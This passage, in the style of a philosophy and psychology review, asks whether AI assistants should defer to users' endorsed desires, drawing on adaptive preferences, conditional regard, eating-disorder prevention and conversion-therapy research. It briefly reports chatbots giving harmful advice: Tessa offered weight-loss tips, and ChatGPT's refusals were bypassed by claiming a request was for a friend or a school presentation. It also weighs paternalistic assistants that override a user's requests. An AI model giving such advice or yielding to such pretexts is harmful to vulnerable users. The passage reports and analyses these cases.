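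Paul Benson illustrates deformed desires with an eighteen-year-old college student. She does very well in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life, but she regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a good deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that she has internalised the fashion industry's norm that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. An internalised norm is a social rule that a person applies to herself without anyone enforcing it. Unlike the fox, who felt better after lowering his opinion of something he couldn't have, the student feels bad because she keeps failing to meet the standard she has taken on.

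### Condemning the wanting

Higher-order desires can be adaptive too, and Colburn is one of the few writers to say so explicitly. He discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband, who strongly wants not to wash the dishes but also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. Colburn suggests that her wish to be obedient might itself be a reaction to how little a chauvinistic society offers an independent-minded woman. He leaves it to psychologists to find out whether this happens, but sees no reason to rule it out in advance.

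The example is a problem for one of the ways Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from character planning. Elster says that "drives" shape adaptive preferences, whereas "meta-preferences", which are higher-order preferences, shape preferences in character planning. When the woman suppresses her reluctance to wash up, a higher-order preference is reshaping a lower one, so on this criterion she is planning her character. Treating character planning as safe therefore requires the same trust in higher-order desires that caused difficulties for Frankfurt.

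Colburn uses the example to reject a definition and doesn't compare the woman's state of mind with the fox's. The two are nearly opposite. The fox has given up the grapes and is at peace. The woman is more like a fox who still thinks the grapes look delicious but believes that decent foxes don't care for grapes, and is ashamed whenever she looks up. The grapes may even be within her reach, because the obstacle is other people's disapproval rather than the height of the vine.

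Turning against a desire isn't always a sign of trouble. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm remarks that the fox would make a good Buddhist if he weren't deceiving himself about the grapes, since a Buddhist should expose the illusion of desire. The ashamed fox has no illusions about the grapes and has turned against her desire, much as Kolm recommends. Colburn also mentions David Zimmerman's worry that Elster can't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone whose options have shrunk drastically tries to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. A novice who chose a monastery from several lives open to him might do exactly the same exercises as a wife with nowhere else to go.

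From the outside, acting against a higher-order adaptive preference looks like ordinary weakness of will. The dieter resolves not to eat cake, eats some, feels ashamed and makes a stricter resolution. The man giving up painkillers goes through the same cycle. Strictly speaking, the dieter may be showing weakness of will, as Huck did, because it makes no difference where the judgement they act against came from. But an observer would be wrong to conclude that someone who has failed by their own standard must need help meeting it.

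An assistant is unlikely to notice the fox. He never asks for grapes and would not endorse a wish for them, so he goes without whether the assistant follows his requests or his endorsements. People who condemn their own desires are much easier to notice, because they state goals, fail to meet them, apologise and ask for firmer reminders. Software like Forethought's "guardian angel" would quickly identify them, and everything in their records would suggest that they need more discipline.

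If a desire survives years of disapproval, that alone is weak evidence that it matters to the person, because addictive cravings survive disapproval too.

### Six mothers

People who wish to be rid of a desire can be in different states of mind. Suppose six mothers of small children each tell an assistant, "I wish I didn't want to go back to work so much." Premise 2 of the objection is that other people's pressure produced some endorsements and that the person has not made them their own. This is true of only some of these women.

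| What lies behind the words | The mother's situation | Does premise 2 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation to what is available | Her town has no nursery places, and wanting a job only makes her miserable. She would apply tomorrow if a place came up. | Only if other people closed off the option in order to keep her at home |
| Lifelong habituation | No married woman she knew as a child had a job. Wanting one feels odd to her, and she has never wondered why. | Only if custom counts as pressure |
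| Internalised norm | Her parents insisted that good mothers stay at home. She now lives far away and her husband would welcome a second income, but she feels selfish whenever she reads a job advert. | Yes, unless she has since made the norm her own |
| Strategic compliance | Her mother-in-law pays the rent and sometimes reads her messages. She wants a job and is quite happy to want one. | No, because she has no such wish |
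| Desire professed for reputation | Her friends admire devoted mothers, and she likes to sound like one. | Not if she is only saying it, but perhaps if she has come to believe it |
| Value learned from others and now held for reasons | Her own mother stayed at home. She has tried both, has thought about what she would miss, and wants these years with her children. | No, because she has made it her own |

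Premise 2 depends mainly on internalised norms, and a single real case of one would make it true. Resignation and habituation can add cases, but only if "pressure" is read broadly. A shortage of nursery places, for example, limits what a mother can do, but it doesn't involve anybody trying to change what she wants.

The objection doesn't apply to the mother who is complying strategically, although endorsement-based assistance could still harm her. An assistant that took her at her word would help talk her out of a job she wants. It would be factually mistaken about what she endorses, and better information could correct the mistake, but that information might be hard to get if the mother-in-law is reading the messages.

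Real people often fit more than one row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the secluded women Uma Narayan writes about acknowledge that seclusion severely limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on the men of their community. They also say that wearing a veil in public signifies modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Their account sounds partly like a shrewd bargain and partly like a value they hold.

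Colburn's test of covert influence identifies only some internalised norms. Suppose that Friedman's woman believes she wants to be obedient because obedience is a virtue, when the real explanation is that she has nowhere else to go. That explanation is covert because she could hardly keep her reason for obeying once she saw that it played no part. Larry, by contrast, could say exactly who taught him that homosexuality is wrong, and knowing this doesn't shake his belief. Many families and religious communities teach their rules openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that women may knowingly adopt practices that their culture openly requires, without unconscious adaptation or weary habit. An imposed desire therefore need not be an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

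An internalised norm is also hard to tell from a value held for reasons, because the mother who feels selfish can give reasons too. Her parents probably taught her some along with the rule, for example that small children need their mothers. If somebody showed her good evidence that children do just as well in nursery, she might feel relieved and apply for a job, or she might feel as selfish as before. Until her reasons are challenged in some such way, she and the mother who has thought it through could have identical conversations with an assistant.

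### Wanting to look good

Reputation may matter more than its single row in the table suggests. The economist Robin Hanson argues in a blog post, *Wanting To Want*, that it is the usual source of conflict between what people want and what they want to want, because "we want to want what makes us look good to others." He asks why people are disturbed by how much they care about a partner's looks and wish they cared more about intelligence. Almost anyone can see who is good-looking, he says, but it is harder to tell who is clever. People who can tell tend to be clever themselves, and they give cleverness more weight when choosing a partner, so caring about intelligence makes a person look intelligent. Hanson suggests that people may have evolved to believe they care about it more than they do, because fooling themselves makes it easier to fool others.

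If this is right, higher-order desires are a strange thing for an assistant to defer to, since they would largely reflect what a person's audience admires. Hanson adds that what people want to want isn't obviously morally better than what they want. Approving of something also takes much less effort than doing it, so people can endorse desires that make them look good without acting on them.

But Hanson offers no data, and his theory fits some wishes much better than others. The man giving up painkillers would still have reasons to want to be free of them even if nobody ever found out. Hanson could reply that self-deception works best when it operates even in private, but that would make the theory very hard to test. It would also make nearly every higher-order desire suspect, including those that people are plainly right to act on. A more useful, modest version of the theory is that what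 people say they want to want depends partly on who they imagine is listening. The same worry led Kim and colleagues to ask their interviewees to design a feed for somebody else.

### Is adaptation the real problem?

Karavolas points out that every preference forms under some restriction, since nobody can choose from unlimited options. Someone who dislikes spicy food might have loved it if they had grown up in a different household. If adapting to circumstances were enough to discredit a preference, every preference would be discredited. Karavolas, following Elster, replies that people can usually recognise how their history shaped an ordinary taste, whereas the fox doesn't realise that his limited options changed what he wants.

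The philosopher Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. Other philosophers often cite them as a reason to revise theories that tie a person's welfare to what the person wants, but Dorsey denies that being adaptive explains what is wrong with a preference. Some cases support him. A dancer who ruins her knee and comes to love teaching, without noticing how her tastes changed, has adapted just as the fox did, yet hardly anyone would say that her enjoyment counts for less. In Vasanti's case, the wrong seems to be that her husband abuses her and she has few ways out, which would be just as wrong if she had never got used to it.

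One reply is that adaptation can still be useful as a warning. An interviewer who knew what Calcutta's widows had got used to would have a reason to examine them instead of recording that they feel fine. But careless outsiders can use the same warning to dismiss the testimony of anyone whose life looks bad to them. People without disabilities, for example, may assume that disabled people who say they are content have merely lowered their expectations.

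Where assistants are concerned, a better reply is that Dorsey's argument is about welfare, while the objection to endorsement-based assistance is about authority. Suppose a carer pressures an old man into changing his will. A court could set the new will aside even if it left his money to a better cause, because the court has to decide whether the choice was his. Similarly, an assistant that refuses a woman's request because she endorses a different desire relies on her approval to justify the refusal. How she came to approve can matter to that justification even if it makes no difference to how well her life goes. Frankfurt would disagree, because he sets no condition on how people come to endorse their desires. Colburn would agree, because he holds that people are autonomous only if they judge for themselves what is valuable, free from influences that take that decision away from them.

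Even so, an adaptive preference may be the person's own. Friedman thinks that a woman who stays with an abusive partner may have weighed the alternatives and rejected them, so her preference to stay could be autonomous. Andrea Westlund allows that women can be freely committed to norms that subordinate them, provided they are prepared to answer to other people for that commitment. Karavolas also concludes that people can hold adapted preferences autonomously if they endorse them on reflection. Many people outside philosophy seem to take a similar view. The survey *Adaptive Preferences* described a woman who endures domestic violence, and found that people tended to see her adaptive attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity. Opinions about one imagined woman can't settle whether women like her are free, and some respondents may have been reluctant to blame a victim. But the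 result suggests that philosophers who regard such attitudes as obviously defective are not simply reporting common sense.

Rosa Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the stage of life from which one judges it. An experience can change a woman so thoroughly that getting what she now wants is best for the person she has become, even if her earlier self would have been better off changing in some other way.

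This helps to explain why the higher-order cases are troubling. Hill's Deferential Wife has arguably completed such a change, and frustrating her preferences now might do her no good. The woman who hates washing the dishes, and hates that she hates it, is still going through one. If an assistant helped her to complete it, she might well be content afterwards. But she might be equally content if she kept her dislike of washing up and lost the guilt, so her future contentment gives the assistant no reason to help remove the dislike rather than the guilt.

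## Family approval and dieting ideals

Psychologists have spent decades studying guilt like that of the woman who hates washing the dishes. They can't directly observe whether a desire is someone's own, but they can ask people why they keep a goal, and some answer that they would feel ashamed to give it up. If someone endorses a goal only out of guilt or hope of approval, the endorsement is arguably not her own, and an assistant would have some reason not to enforce it.

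### From pressure to conviction

Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation associated with the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is the best-developed tool for asking this. It places motives on a scale, which *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (Assor, Roth and Deci, 2004) sets out in detail. Take the student whose parents chose her career. Under external regulation, at one end of the scale, she attends lectures because her parents pay the fees and would stop if she didn't. Next comes introjection, which means taking on a goal to avoid guilt or shame or to keep approval, without accepting its value. Her parents may no longer check on her, but she feels worthless whenever she misses a class. With identification, she has come to think the work is worth doing, and with integration, that conviction also fits the other things she cares about. If she just enjoyed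 the work, her motivation would be intrinsic and she would have had nothing to internalise.

Psychologists call external and introjected motives "controlled", and the rest "autonomous". Most of the six mothers who wished they didn't want to go back to work can be placed roughly on this scale. The one whose mother-in-law pays the rent is under external pressure, the one who feels selfish reading job adverts has introjected a rule, and the one who tried both lives and chose her children has at least identified with her choice.

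Introjection is close to the imposed desire that the objection relies on, but the two are not the same. The studies mostly examine why people pursue a goal such as studying, and seldom why they wish they had a different desire. The question is easy to adapt ("Why do you wish you wanted this career?"), but the existing results may not apply to such wishes.

The scale also measures how a motive feels. Someone who took on a norm early and never resented it would probably report a sense of choice, so Hill's Deferential Wife might score as thoroughly autonomous. Guilt can mislead in the opposite direction, since the man giving up painkillers may feel awful about letting his sister down and also be convinced, for good reasons, that he should stop. Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*, point out that people can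 hold autonomous and controlled motives for the same goal, and that the two are often weakly related or unrelated. An assistant that found guilt behind an endorsement would still have to ask whether the person had other motives too.

### Love with conditions

Assor and colleagues studied conditional regard, one of the more troubling ways parents teach a child to value something. Parents who use it give more affection when the child does what they want and less when the child doesn't. The researchers expected it to produce introjection, because a child who has to earn her parents' esteem could easily come to base her self-esteem on the same behavior.

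The main test involved 110 university students in two sessions, two or three weeks apart. The students recalled how far each parent's affection had depended on whether they controlled their emotions, were considerate to others, did well at school, or practised sport. They also rated how much inner pressure they now felt to do these things. One item read, "Sometimes I feel that my need to study hard controls me". In all four areas, and for both parents, students who remembered more conditional affection tended to report more inner compulsion. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.53, and seven of the eight were statistically significant. Conditional affection was either unrelated or negatively related to a sense of choice.

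The results for schoolwork are the most relevant to the student and the least consistent. In this sample, students whose parents made affection conditional on schoolwork felt more inner compulsion to study, though the link was clear only for fathers (0.35) and marginal for mothers (0.15). These students also felt more resentment, especially towards their mothers (0.51), and their self-esteem fluctuated more. Conditional affection had practically no relation to how hard students said they studied. Assor and colleagues suggest that assignments and other commitments largely determine how much university students work, which is plausible.

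The relation was strongest and most consistent for emotional control. Assor and colleagues observe that this was the only one of the four areas where complying meant suppressing something the child already felt moved to do. To study or practise a sport, a child mainly has to overcome inertia. The wife who wishes she disagreed with her husband less and the dieter who wishes they didn't want cake are both trying to hold something back. If the pattern generalises, guilt may play a larger part in their endorsements than in the student's. Assor and colleagues did not ask participants about such wishes, so this is an extrapolation.

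Assor and colleagues report that students whose parents had shown conditional affection still suffered emotional harm years later, with no sign that it had led to a greater sense of choice. This is evidence against one possible defence of strict parents, that introjection is generally temporary and a child who first practises the piano to please her mother will later come to love it. But the researchers measured everyone at one stage of life, so they could not see who had changed.

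They also surveyed 124 mothers of female university students. The mothers reported how much their own parents' affection had depended on schoolwork, and the daughters described the mothers' affection. Mothers who remembered conditional affection had lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of parenting that gives children a say. Their daughters were also more likely to describe them as using conditional affection (the correlation was 0.21 with the grandmothers' behaviour and 0.36 with the grandfathers'). Some women therefore seem to have adopted the practice that hurt them as their own view of how to raise children. Because mothers and daughters reported separately, one person's gloomy memory can't explain the link, but shared temperament or community expectations might.

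### How well the findings hold up

Almost all the findings in the 2004 paper are correlations between questionnaire answers, many of them about childhood. Assor and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that follow families over time. A student who resents her mother may remember her as colder than she was.

Some later work used better measures. In *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard*, Roth, Assor and colleagues studied two groups of Israeli ninth-graders, 169 and 156 of them, using reports from more than one kind of informant. They measured whether parents gave extra affection when children complied separately from whether they withdrew it when children failed. Withdrawal predicted resentment towards parents.

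Haines and Schutte (2022) then pooled 31 samples in *Parental conditional regard*. Conditional regard correlated with introjection at 0.33, and more weakly with self-esteem that depends on meeting standards (0.29) and depressive symptoms (0.22). The introjection result is less solid as a replication than it may appear, because it rests on only five samples totaling 683 people. One is the 2004 student sample, and three others come from studies led by Roth. Independent teams have done much more to confirm the link with fragile self-esteem than the link with introjection.

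Haines and Schutte also found that introjection correlated more strongly with extra affection for compliance (0.33) than with the withdrawal of affection (0.20). Depressive symptoms correlated with withdrawal (0.40) but hardly at all with extra affection. So looking for cruelty may miss an imposed desire. The student's parents may have been delighted with her whenever she talked about the career, and a little subdued when she talked about anything else. She could then truthfully describe a warm home, and an assistant that searched her messages for threats or insults would find none.

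One objection is that this is a Western worry about independence. In many families, a daughter who lets her parents guide her career is doing something she believes in. Self-determination theory can allow for that, because it counts a choice as autonomous if the person accepts its value, even when the idea came from somebody else. *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 238 studies with more than 126,000 participants, found that children of psychologically controlling parents tended to be worse off (effect size 0.26), and that this held across regions and across more and less individualist countries. Psychological control is broader than conditional regard, because it also includes shaming and personal attacks. A child can also be worse off for her upbringing without having imposed desires, so the result supports the claim about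 harm better than the claim about ownership.

Even if these correlations were exactly right, they would do little to help classify one person's desires. For schoolwork, Haines and Schutte put the correlation between conditional regard and introjection at 0.23. If both are normally distributed, learning that a student received more conditional regard than average raises the chance that her drive to study is more introjected than average from 50 per cent to about 57. A researcher comparing thousands of families can detect that difference, but an assistant that relied on it to judge one student would be wrong about 43 per cent of the time.

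### Does a guilty goal pay off?

Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, proposed the self-concordance model, which bears on how the student is likely to fare in a career pursued out of guilt. A goal is self-concordant to the extent that it fits a person's developing interests and core values. They predicted that people put more sustained effort into such goals and so reach them more often, and that reaching them does people more good because it satisfies basic psychological needs.

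Sheldon and Elliot tested the model on three longitudinal data sets. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* describes one group of 169 American students followed for three months. At the start of a semester, each student listed ten things they were typically trying to do in daily life and rated several reasons for each, from "because somebody else wants you to" to conviction and enjoyment. A smaller group of 73 students, also in the database, named three goals instead. The self-concordance score is the strength of autonomous reasons, such as conviction, minus the strength of controlled ones, such as guilt.

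Sezer and colleagues have since combined 77 reports on the model. Autonomous motives went with moderately more progress towards a goal, while controlled motives had no relation to progress in either direction. On average, then, the student's guilt would neither help her finish the degree nor stop her. The missing ingredient would be any conviction or interest of her own. But controlled motives include outside pressure as well as guilt, so the result doesn't isolate introjection. (Among students in particular, working to protect one's self-worth does tend to go with persistence, and also with more signs of distress.)

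The most important prediction for the student is that success would mean less to her if the goal was never really hers. Sezer and colleagues open with the tennis player Andre Agassi, whose father started him at the age of two and who reported feeling empty on becoming the world's number one. In Sheldon and Elliot's own data, reaching a goal was more strongly associated with well-being and satisfied needs when the goal was more self-concordant, as predicted, but the interaction effects were small to moderate (standardised coefficients of 0.11 for well-being in one study and 0.21 for satisfied needs in another). Of the few later tests, one found a similar effect, though the model fitted better without it, another found none, and an unpublished one found the reverse. An assistant would therefore be rash to tell the student that a career she entered out of guilt will leave her empty.

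An assistant can use these studies to ask better questions. The student will say yes to "Do you want to want this career?" whether she is convinced or merely ashamed. Her answers are more likely to differ between the two cases if the assistant asks what she thinks would be good about the work, or how she would feel if her parents changed their minds tomorrow. Relief would hint at introjection but wouldn't prove it, because people also feel relieved when they are excused from things they value, such as running a marathon.

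Assor and colleagues think parenting leads to real acceptance when parents take the child's point of view seriously, acknowledge how she feels about what they are asking, and explain why it matters, without making their love depend on whether she does it. If the student's parents had recommended the same career this way, she might have made the idea her own. An assistant could talk to her similarly, giving her good information about the career and leaving her free to dislike it, which would help her whether or not her wish is imposed.

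### The dieter's reasons

Diet culture influences people through strangers, advertisements and doctors as well as parents, and it mixes sensible advice with contempt. Jennifer Sommers (2015) describes this mixture frankly in her philosophy thesis, *Overeating, Obesity, and Weakness of the Will*. She recounts gaining weight after a serious back injury, judging that all things considered she ought to lose it, and then repeatedly failing to keep her resolution. She calls herself a textbook case of akrasia.

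Sommers also writes that being fat was so shameful that for years she avoided the subject by writing about drug addiction. She was puzzled by how harshly people judge fat people, and suspected that they treat a large body as visible evidence of a weak will. Her judgement that she should diet therefore had at least two supports: a concern about health, which she could defend with reasons, and a stigma that she thought made no sense. She doesn't claim that the stigma produced her judgement. But if an assistant had held her to her resolution, even she might have found it hard to say how much of that resolution was based on health.

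Sommers argues that weakness of will seems more mysterious than it is because philosophers ignore the social setting in which people act, and that people may have good reasons to overeat or neglect their health. The objection to endorsement-based assistance does not require claims this strong.

### Arguing against the thin ideal

The psychologist Eric Stice and his colleagues have tried to change this kind of endorsement directly. They use the concept of thin-ideal internalisation, the extent to which someone has adopted society's ideal of thinness as her own standard. Most people know that magazines favour thin women, but a woman who has internalised the ideal also agrees that thinner women are more attractive and measures herself by it, as Benson's college student did.

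Their prevention programme, the Body Project, relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they say or do conflicts with what they believe. Young women who are unhappy with their bodies meet in small groups and argue against the ideal. They discuss the downsides of pursuing it, role-play talking someone out of it, and write to an imaginary younger girl about the harm it does. After saying all this in front of others, they tend to shift their own beliefs towards what they said.

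In 2008, Stice's team reported a trial of 481 adolescent girls and young women with body dissatisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned them to the dissonance programme (three one-hour sessions), a programme about lasting healthy habits, a writing exercise, or a group that only filled in questionnaires. Compared with the questionnaire group, the dissonance group, who had argued against the ideal, showed larger falls in internalisation and body dissatisfaction over the next two to three years. Their risk of developing an eating disorder over three years was 60 per cent lower.

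This is much stronger evidence than the family studies provide, because random assignment means we can attribute the difference to the programme. These young women had held a standard for years and suffered for it, yet only three hours of argument weakened it enough to protect some of them from a serious illness. If they had asked an AI assistant the week before the programme to keep them to a strict diet, the assistant would have seen every outward sign of a settled endorsement.

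The trial shows that the participants' endorsement of the ideal was less settled than it looked, but not that the ideal was never really theirs. Dissonance works whether or not the arguments are good. People who publicly argue for almost anything tend to move towards it, and young women who spent three hours praising thinness might well have become more attached to it. Some participants may have replaced the magazines' standard with the group's. A man who had just resolved to give up painkillers might also waver after three hours of arguing for them, but that wouldn't show that his resolution had been imposed on him.

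The healthy-habits programme didn't ask anyone to argue against thinness, yet it also reduced internalisation and cut the risk of eating disorders by about as much (61 per cent). So people can come to internalise the ideal less without arguing against it, and the lower rate of illness does not by itself show that rejecting the ideal is what protects people.

A later trial by the same team, with 680 young women, is more relevant to software. Women in groups led by trained fellow students did best. Those who worked through an internet version alone developed eating disorders at about the same rate as those who only watched an educational video. One possible reason is that saying something to a screen commits a person less than saying it to her peers. A chatbot that copied the exercises might therefore not reproduce the benefit.

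These are all average effects. Some participants kept the ideal and stayed well, and others would have dropped it without any programme. The results don't show which kind of person a particular dieter is.

### People who value the illness

Some endorsements are very persistent. In 2003 Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart published interviews with ten young women aged 13 to 21 who had anorexia nervosa. Most did well on a standard test of whether patients can understand and reason about their treatment. But several described the illness as part of who they were, and one thought her whole personality would be different if it disappeared. Another said she hadn't wanted to die, but losing weight had mattered more to her.

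On Frankfurt's theory, it is hard to fault such a patient if she is wholehearted. She wants to restrict what she eats, approves of wanting it, and treats her hunger as an intruder. Tan and her colleagues suggested instead that the illness may produce some of the values behind a patient's refusal of treatment, so that she can reason perfectly well from values that are not authentically hers. Their suggestion is attractive because people who recover often look back on those values as foreign to them. But people who give up a religion or leave a marriage may do the same, and a doctor who can set aside a patient's values as symptoms has a great deal of power over her. Ten interviews are also too few to show how common these attitudes are.

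The objection also applies less clearly to these patients than to the dieter, because anorexia is not simply an extreme form of diet culture. Most people who grow up with the thin ideal never develop anorexia. A patient's endorsement may therefore not reflect her own values, even though nobody imposed it on her. An assistant doesn't have to settle whose values they are before declining to help a starving person eat less, because the danger is reason enough.

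### When chatbots help with restriction

The best-known failure of this kind involved Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot. The association withdrew it in May 2023 after Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published examples of the weight-loss advice it had given her. Researchers had designed Tessa to deliver a prevention programme through prewritten replies, and the company that operated it later added generative AI. Much of the advice would have been unremarkable on a fitness site, but Tessa's users had come to it because they were worried about their eating.

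Later tests looked at general-purpose assistants. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that its researchers had posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 53 per cent of 1,200 responses harmful, and could often get round refusals by saying the information was for a friend or a school presentation. The percentage combines all three subjects and predates several generations of OpenAI's models, so it is a poor guide to how assistants behave now.

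In cases like these, the user usually asks for help eating less and also approves of her desire to eat less. An assistant that deferred to her requests would therefore make the same mistake as one that deferred to her endorsements, and a rule against assisting with dangerous food restriction would correct both.

The two designs respond differently when the same user gets hungry later that evening and asks for a recipe. An assistant that simply answers requests would give her one, while an endorsement-based assistant might remind her of the goal she set that morning and ask whether she really wants to eat. That reminder could help if she has a medical reason to watch her diet, but if she is developing an eating disorder, her request for a recipe may be healthier than the goal. A safety test that only checks whether an assistant refuses dangerous requests would miss this failure, because asking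 for a recipe isn't dangerous.

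## Religious communities and the wish to be rid of a desire

A believer who wishes he didn't want a same-sex relationship may have thought harder about that wish than most dieters have about theirs. He can say why he thinks the desire is wrong, and he may have prayed about it for years. He loves the people who taught him, and they might shun him if he acted on the desire. He holds the conviction sincerely and his community enforces it, so even he may not know how much of his wish comes from conviction and how much from social pressure.

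People in his position have asked for help for decades. Researchers use the term "sexual orientation change efforts" for attempts to reduce attraction to one's own sex or increase attraction to the other through therapy, prayer or willpower. Efforts led by a therapist are better known as conversion therapy. A therapist or minister who offers this help to adults who request it is the closest human precedent for an assistant that defers to an endorsed wish.

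### What people ask for, and why

The American Psychological Association's task force report, *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), says that these people, in studies from the preceding decade, were mostly white, well-educated men who considered religion extremely important. Many were Latter-day Saints, evangelical Christians or Orthodox Jews. Many wanted to change because they believed that homosexuality was sinful. Some feared that their families or congregations would reject them, and some loved what their religion gave them but could see no place in it for a gay man. Others had met gay people only in bars and cruising areas, and had concluded that gay life was lonely and desperate.

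Some of the patients hadn't asked to change their orientation. Courts sent some of the men in the early studies for treatment. In later research that the task force cites, patients had told a professional that they were confused or distressed about their orientation, and the professional had suggested trying to change it. An assistant could make the same mistake if it took "I feel awful about this" to mean "help me stop".

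Many participants said that the efforts had helped them by giving them somewhere to talk, other people with the same conflict, and ways of living by their faith. "Ex-gay" religious groups treated homosexuality as an ordinary sin and expected members to relapse, so they saw a lapse as something to forgive, not as proof that someone was beyond saving. The task force observed that many kinds of support groups provide similar benefits, including religious groups that accept gay members.

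Other participants described depression, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts. Some lost their faith, and some had cut themselves off from gay friends and possible partners. When the efforts failed, people often blamed their own weakness or unworthiness.

### Does it work, and does it do harm?

The task force reviewed peer-reviewed studies in English from 1960 to 2007. Only a few, all from between 1969 and 1978, came close to being proper experiments, and only one of those compared treated people with untreated people. Participants mostly remained attracted to their own sex. Some became less aroused in the laboratory, but there was little evidence that this carried over into daily life. The task force concluded that lasting change was unlikely and that there was some risk of harm, especially from aversive methods (which pair arousal with something unpleasant). It also said that none of the studies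 from 1999 to 2007 was good enough to establish whether treatment produced lasting change or caused harm.

Later studies were larger but had trouble establishing causation. In 2020 John Blosnich and colleagues used Generations, a survey of a nationally representative sample of American sexual minority adults. People who had been through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having had suicidal thoughts, and 88 per cent higher odds of a suicide attempt with minor injury. But the survey covered people's whole lives, so someone might have attempted suicide at 16 and sought help to change at 20, perhaps because of the same misery.

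The sociologist Paul Sullins, affiliated with the Ruth Institute, a conservative Christian group, raised this objection in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (2022). He reanalysed the data, trying to put events in order and to allow for other causes of suicidality, and reported no behavioural harm. In a commentary with the same title, Meyer and Blosnich (2022) replied that his solutions were flawed. Sullins's criticism of the timing is fair even if his reanalysis is flawed, because a survey taken once can't easily separate the effect of trying to change from the effect of growing up among people who think you should.

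Evidence that the efforts succeed is weaker still. In *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (Sullins, 2024), 72 very religious men who had completed such efforts described their attractions, and 32 per cent reported moving from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual. The study used a convenience sample with no comparison group, and men who have given years to an effort have reason to hope it worked.

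The best recent study is *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination* (Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues, 2026), which followed current and former Latter-day Saints from 2022 to 2024. The research team deliberately included people who disagree, with members who are religious and secular, conservative and liberal, gay and straight, and they registered their analysis plan in advance. They asked participants at each date how attracted they were to men and to women, rather than whether they had changed. Of the 315 people who answered both times, 43 were trying to change their attractions in 2022 or had stopped trying within the past year. Their attractions shifted no more than the other participants' did.

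This group also had more depressive symptoms, averaging 9.7 on a 27-point scale in 2022, against 6.9 for the others, and 7.8 against 5.9 two years later. Suicidality did not differ at either date. The gap in depression was already there when the study began and had narrowed slightly by the end, though Lefevor and colleagues write of "adverse health impacts". They had no measure of depression from before people started trying, and they acknowledge that the study's limitations severely impede causal conclusions. The group was small, at 43 people, and only 57 per cent of the 2022 sample took part again.

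About three-quarters of the participants had tried to change at some time. Of the 43 who were trying or had recently stopped in 2022, only 16 were still in that group two years later. The study doesn't show why the others gave up. Some may have concluded that it was hopeless, and others may have left the church or grown older. But an assistant that recorded their wish in 2022 and still acted on it in 2024 would have been wrong about most of them.

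### Whose decision is it?

Some therapists defend offering this help as a matter of self-determination. If a competent adult who understands the poor odds asks for help living by his faith, a therapist who refuses seems to be putting her own view of sexuality ahead of his. Christopher Rosik, Mark Yarhouse and Warren Throckmorton made similar arguments in the early 2000s. Rosik and Yarhouse are also on Lefevor's team, which is one reason to take seriously the team's failure to find change.

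The psychologist Gerald Davison had argued since the 1970s that such requests are much less free than they look. In his view, people ask to change because others despise what they are, and a therapist who agrees to help reinforces the idea that something is wrong with them. He thought therapists should stop offering the treatment, even to clients who ask for it.

Some evidence supports part of this. The American Psychological Association's task force cites research by Tozer and Hayes, who compared people for whom religion is an end in itself with people for whom it is a search. In both groups, those who sought to change their sexual orientation had absorbed more of the stigma against homosexuality. But this correlation doesn't show that stigma produced any particular man's request. Stigma also attaches to heroin addiction, so Davison's argument, like the contrast between Mimi and Larry, also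 depends on the claim that homosexuality is not bad for the person. That claim is well supported, but a conservative believer would say it leaves out what God wants.

The task force had another reply, which seems stronger and doesn't depend on where the wish came from. A professional isn't obliged to provide whatever a client asks for, and a treatment that probably won't work and may hurt the client gives him little control over his life. Patients do sometimes accept treatments that are unlikely to work, as when they join a trial of an experimental drug. But a religious client may conclude from the failure of his treatment that God finds him unworthy, which patients in a drug trial don't usually do.

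Instead of change efforts, the task force recommended therapy without a predetermined outcome. The therapist accepts the client, takes his faith seriously, tells him what the research shows, and helps him examine how stigma affects his thinking. The client then decides for himself how to live, and may choose celibacy. Throckmorton (2009), in *Sexual identity*, called the task force's report high quality and praised its discussion of religion and values, so the two sides agreed more on this than their dispute over change efforts might suggest.

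### What the Supreme Court decided

In the US Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged a 2019 Colorado law. The law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, or to reduce same-sex attractions, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Chiles said she starts with no predetermined goals, asks clients about theirs, and then looks for ways to help. Some clients are content with their sexuality and want help with their families, while others want to "reduce or eliminate unwanted sexual attractions". Endorsement-based assistance could be described in the same way as her method.

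On 31 March the Court ruled for her by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado's law, when applied to talk therapy, discriminates by viewpoint, because a counsellor may encourage a gay teenager to accept his orientation but may not help him try to change it. The lower courts should therefore have applied a much stricter free-speech test under the First Amendment. Chiles did not contest the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks.

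The decision was about what a state may forbid a counsellor to say. The justices did not find that the counselling works or is safe, and Gorsuch described how best to help such minors as a matter of "fierce public debate". Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in a concurring opinion that a law banning therapy that affirms a gay identity would fail for the same reason. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did address whether the counselling helps, citing a broad medical consensus that it is ineffective, stigmatises patients and sets them an unattainable goal. Someone could accept her account of the harm and still agree with the majority about speech.

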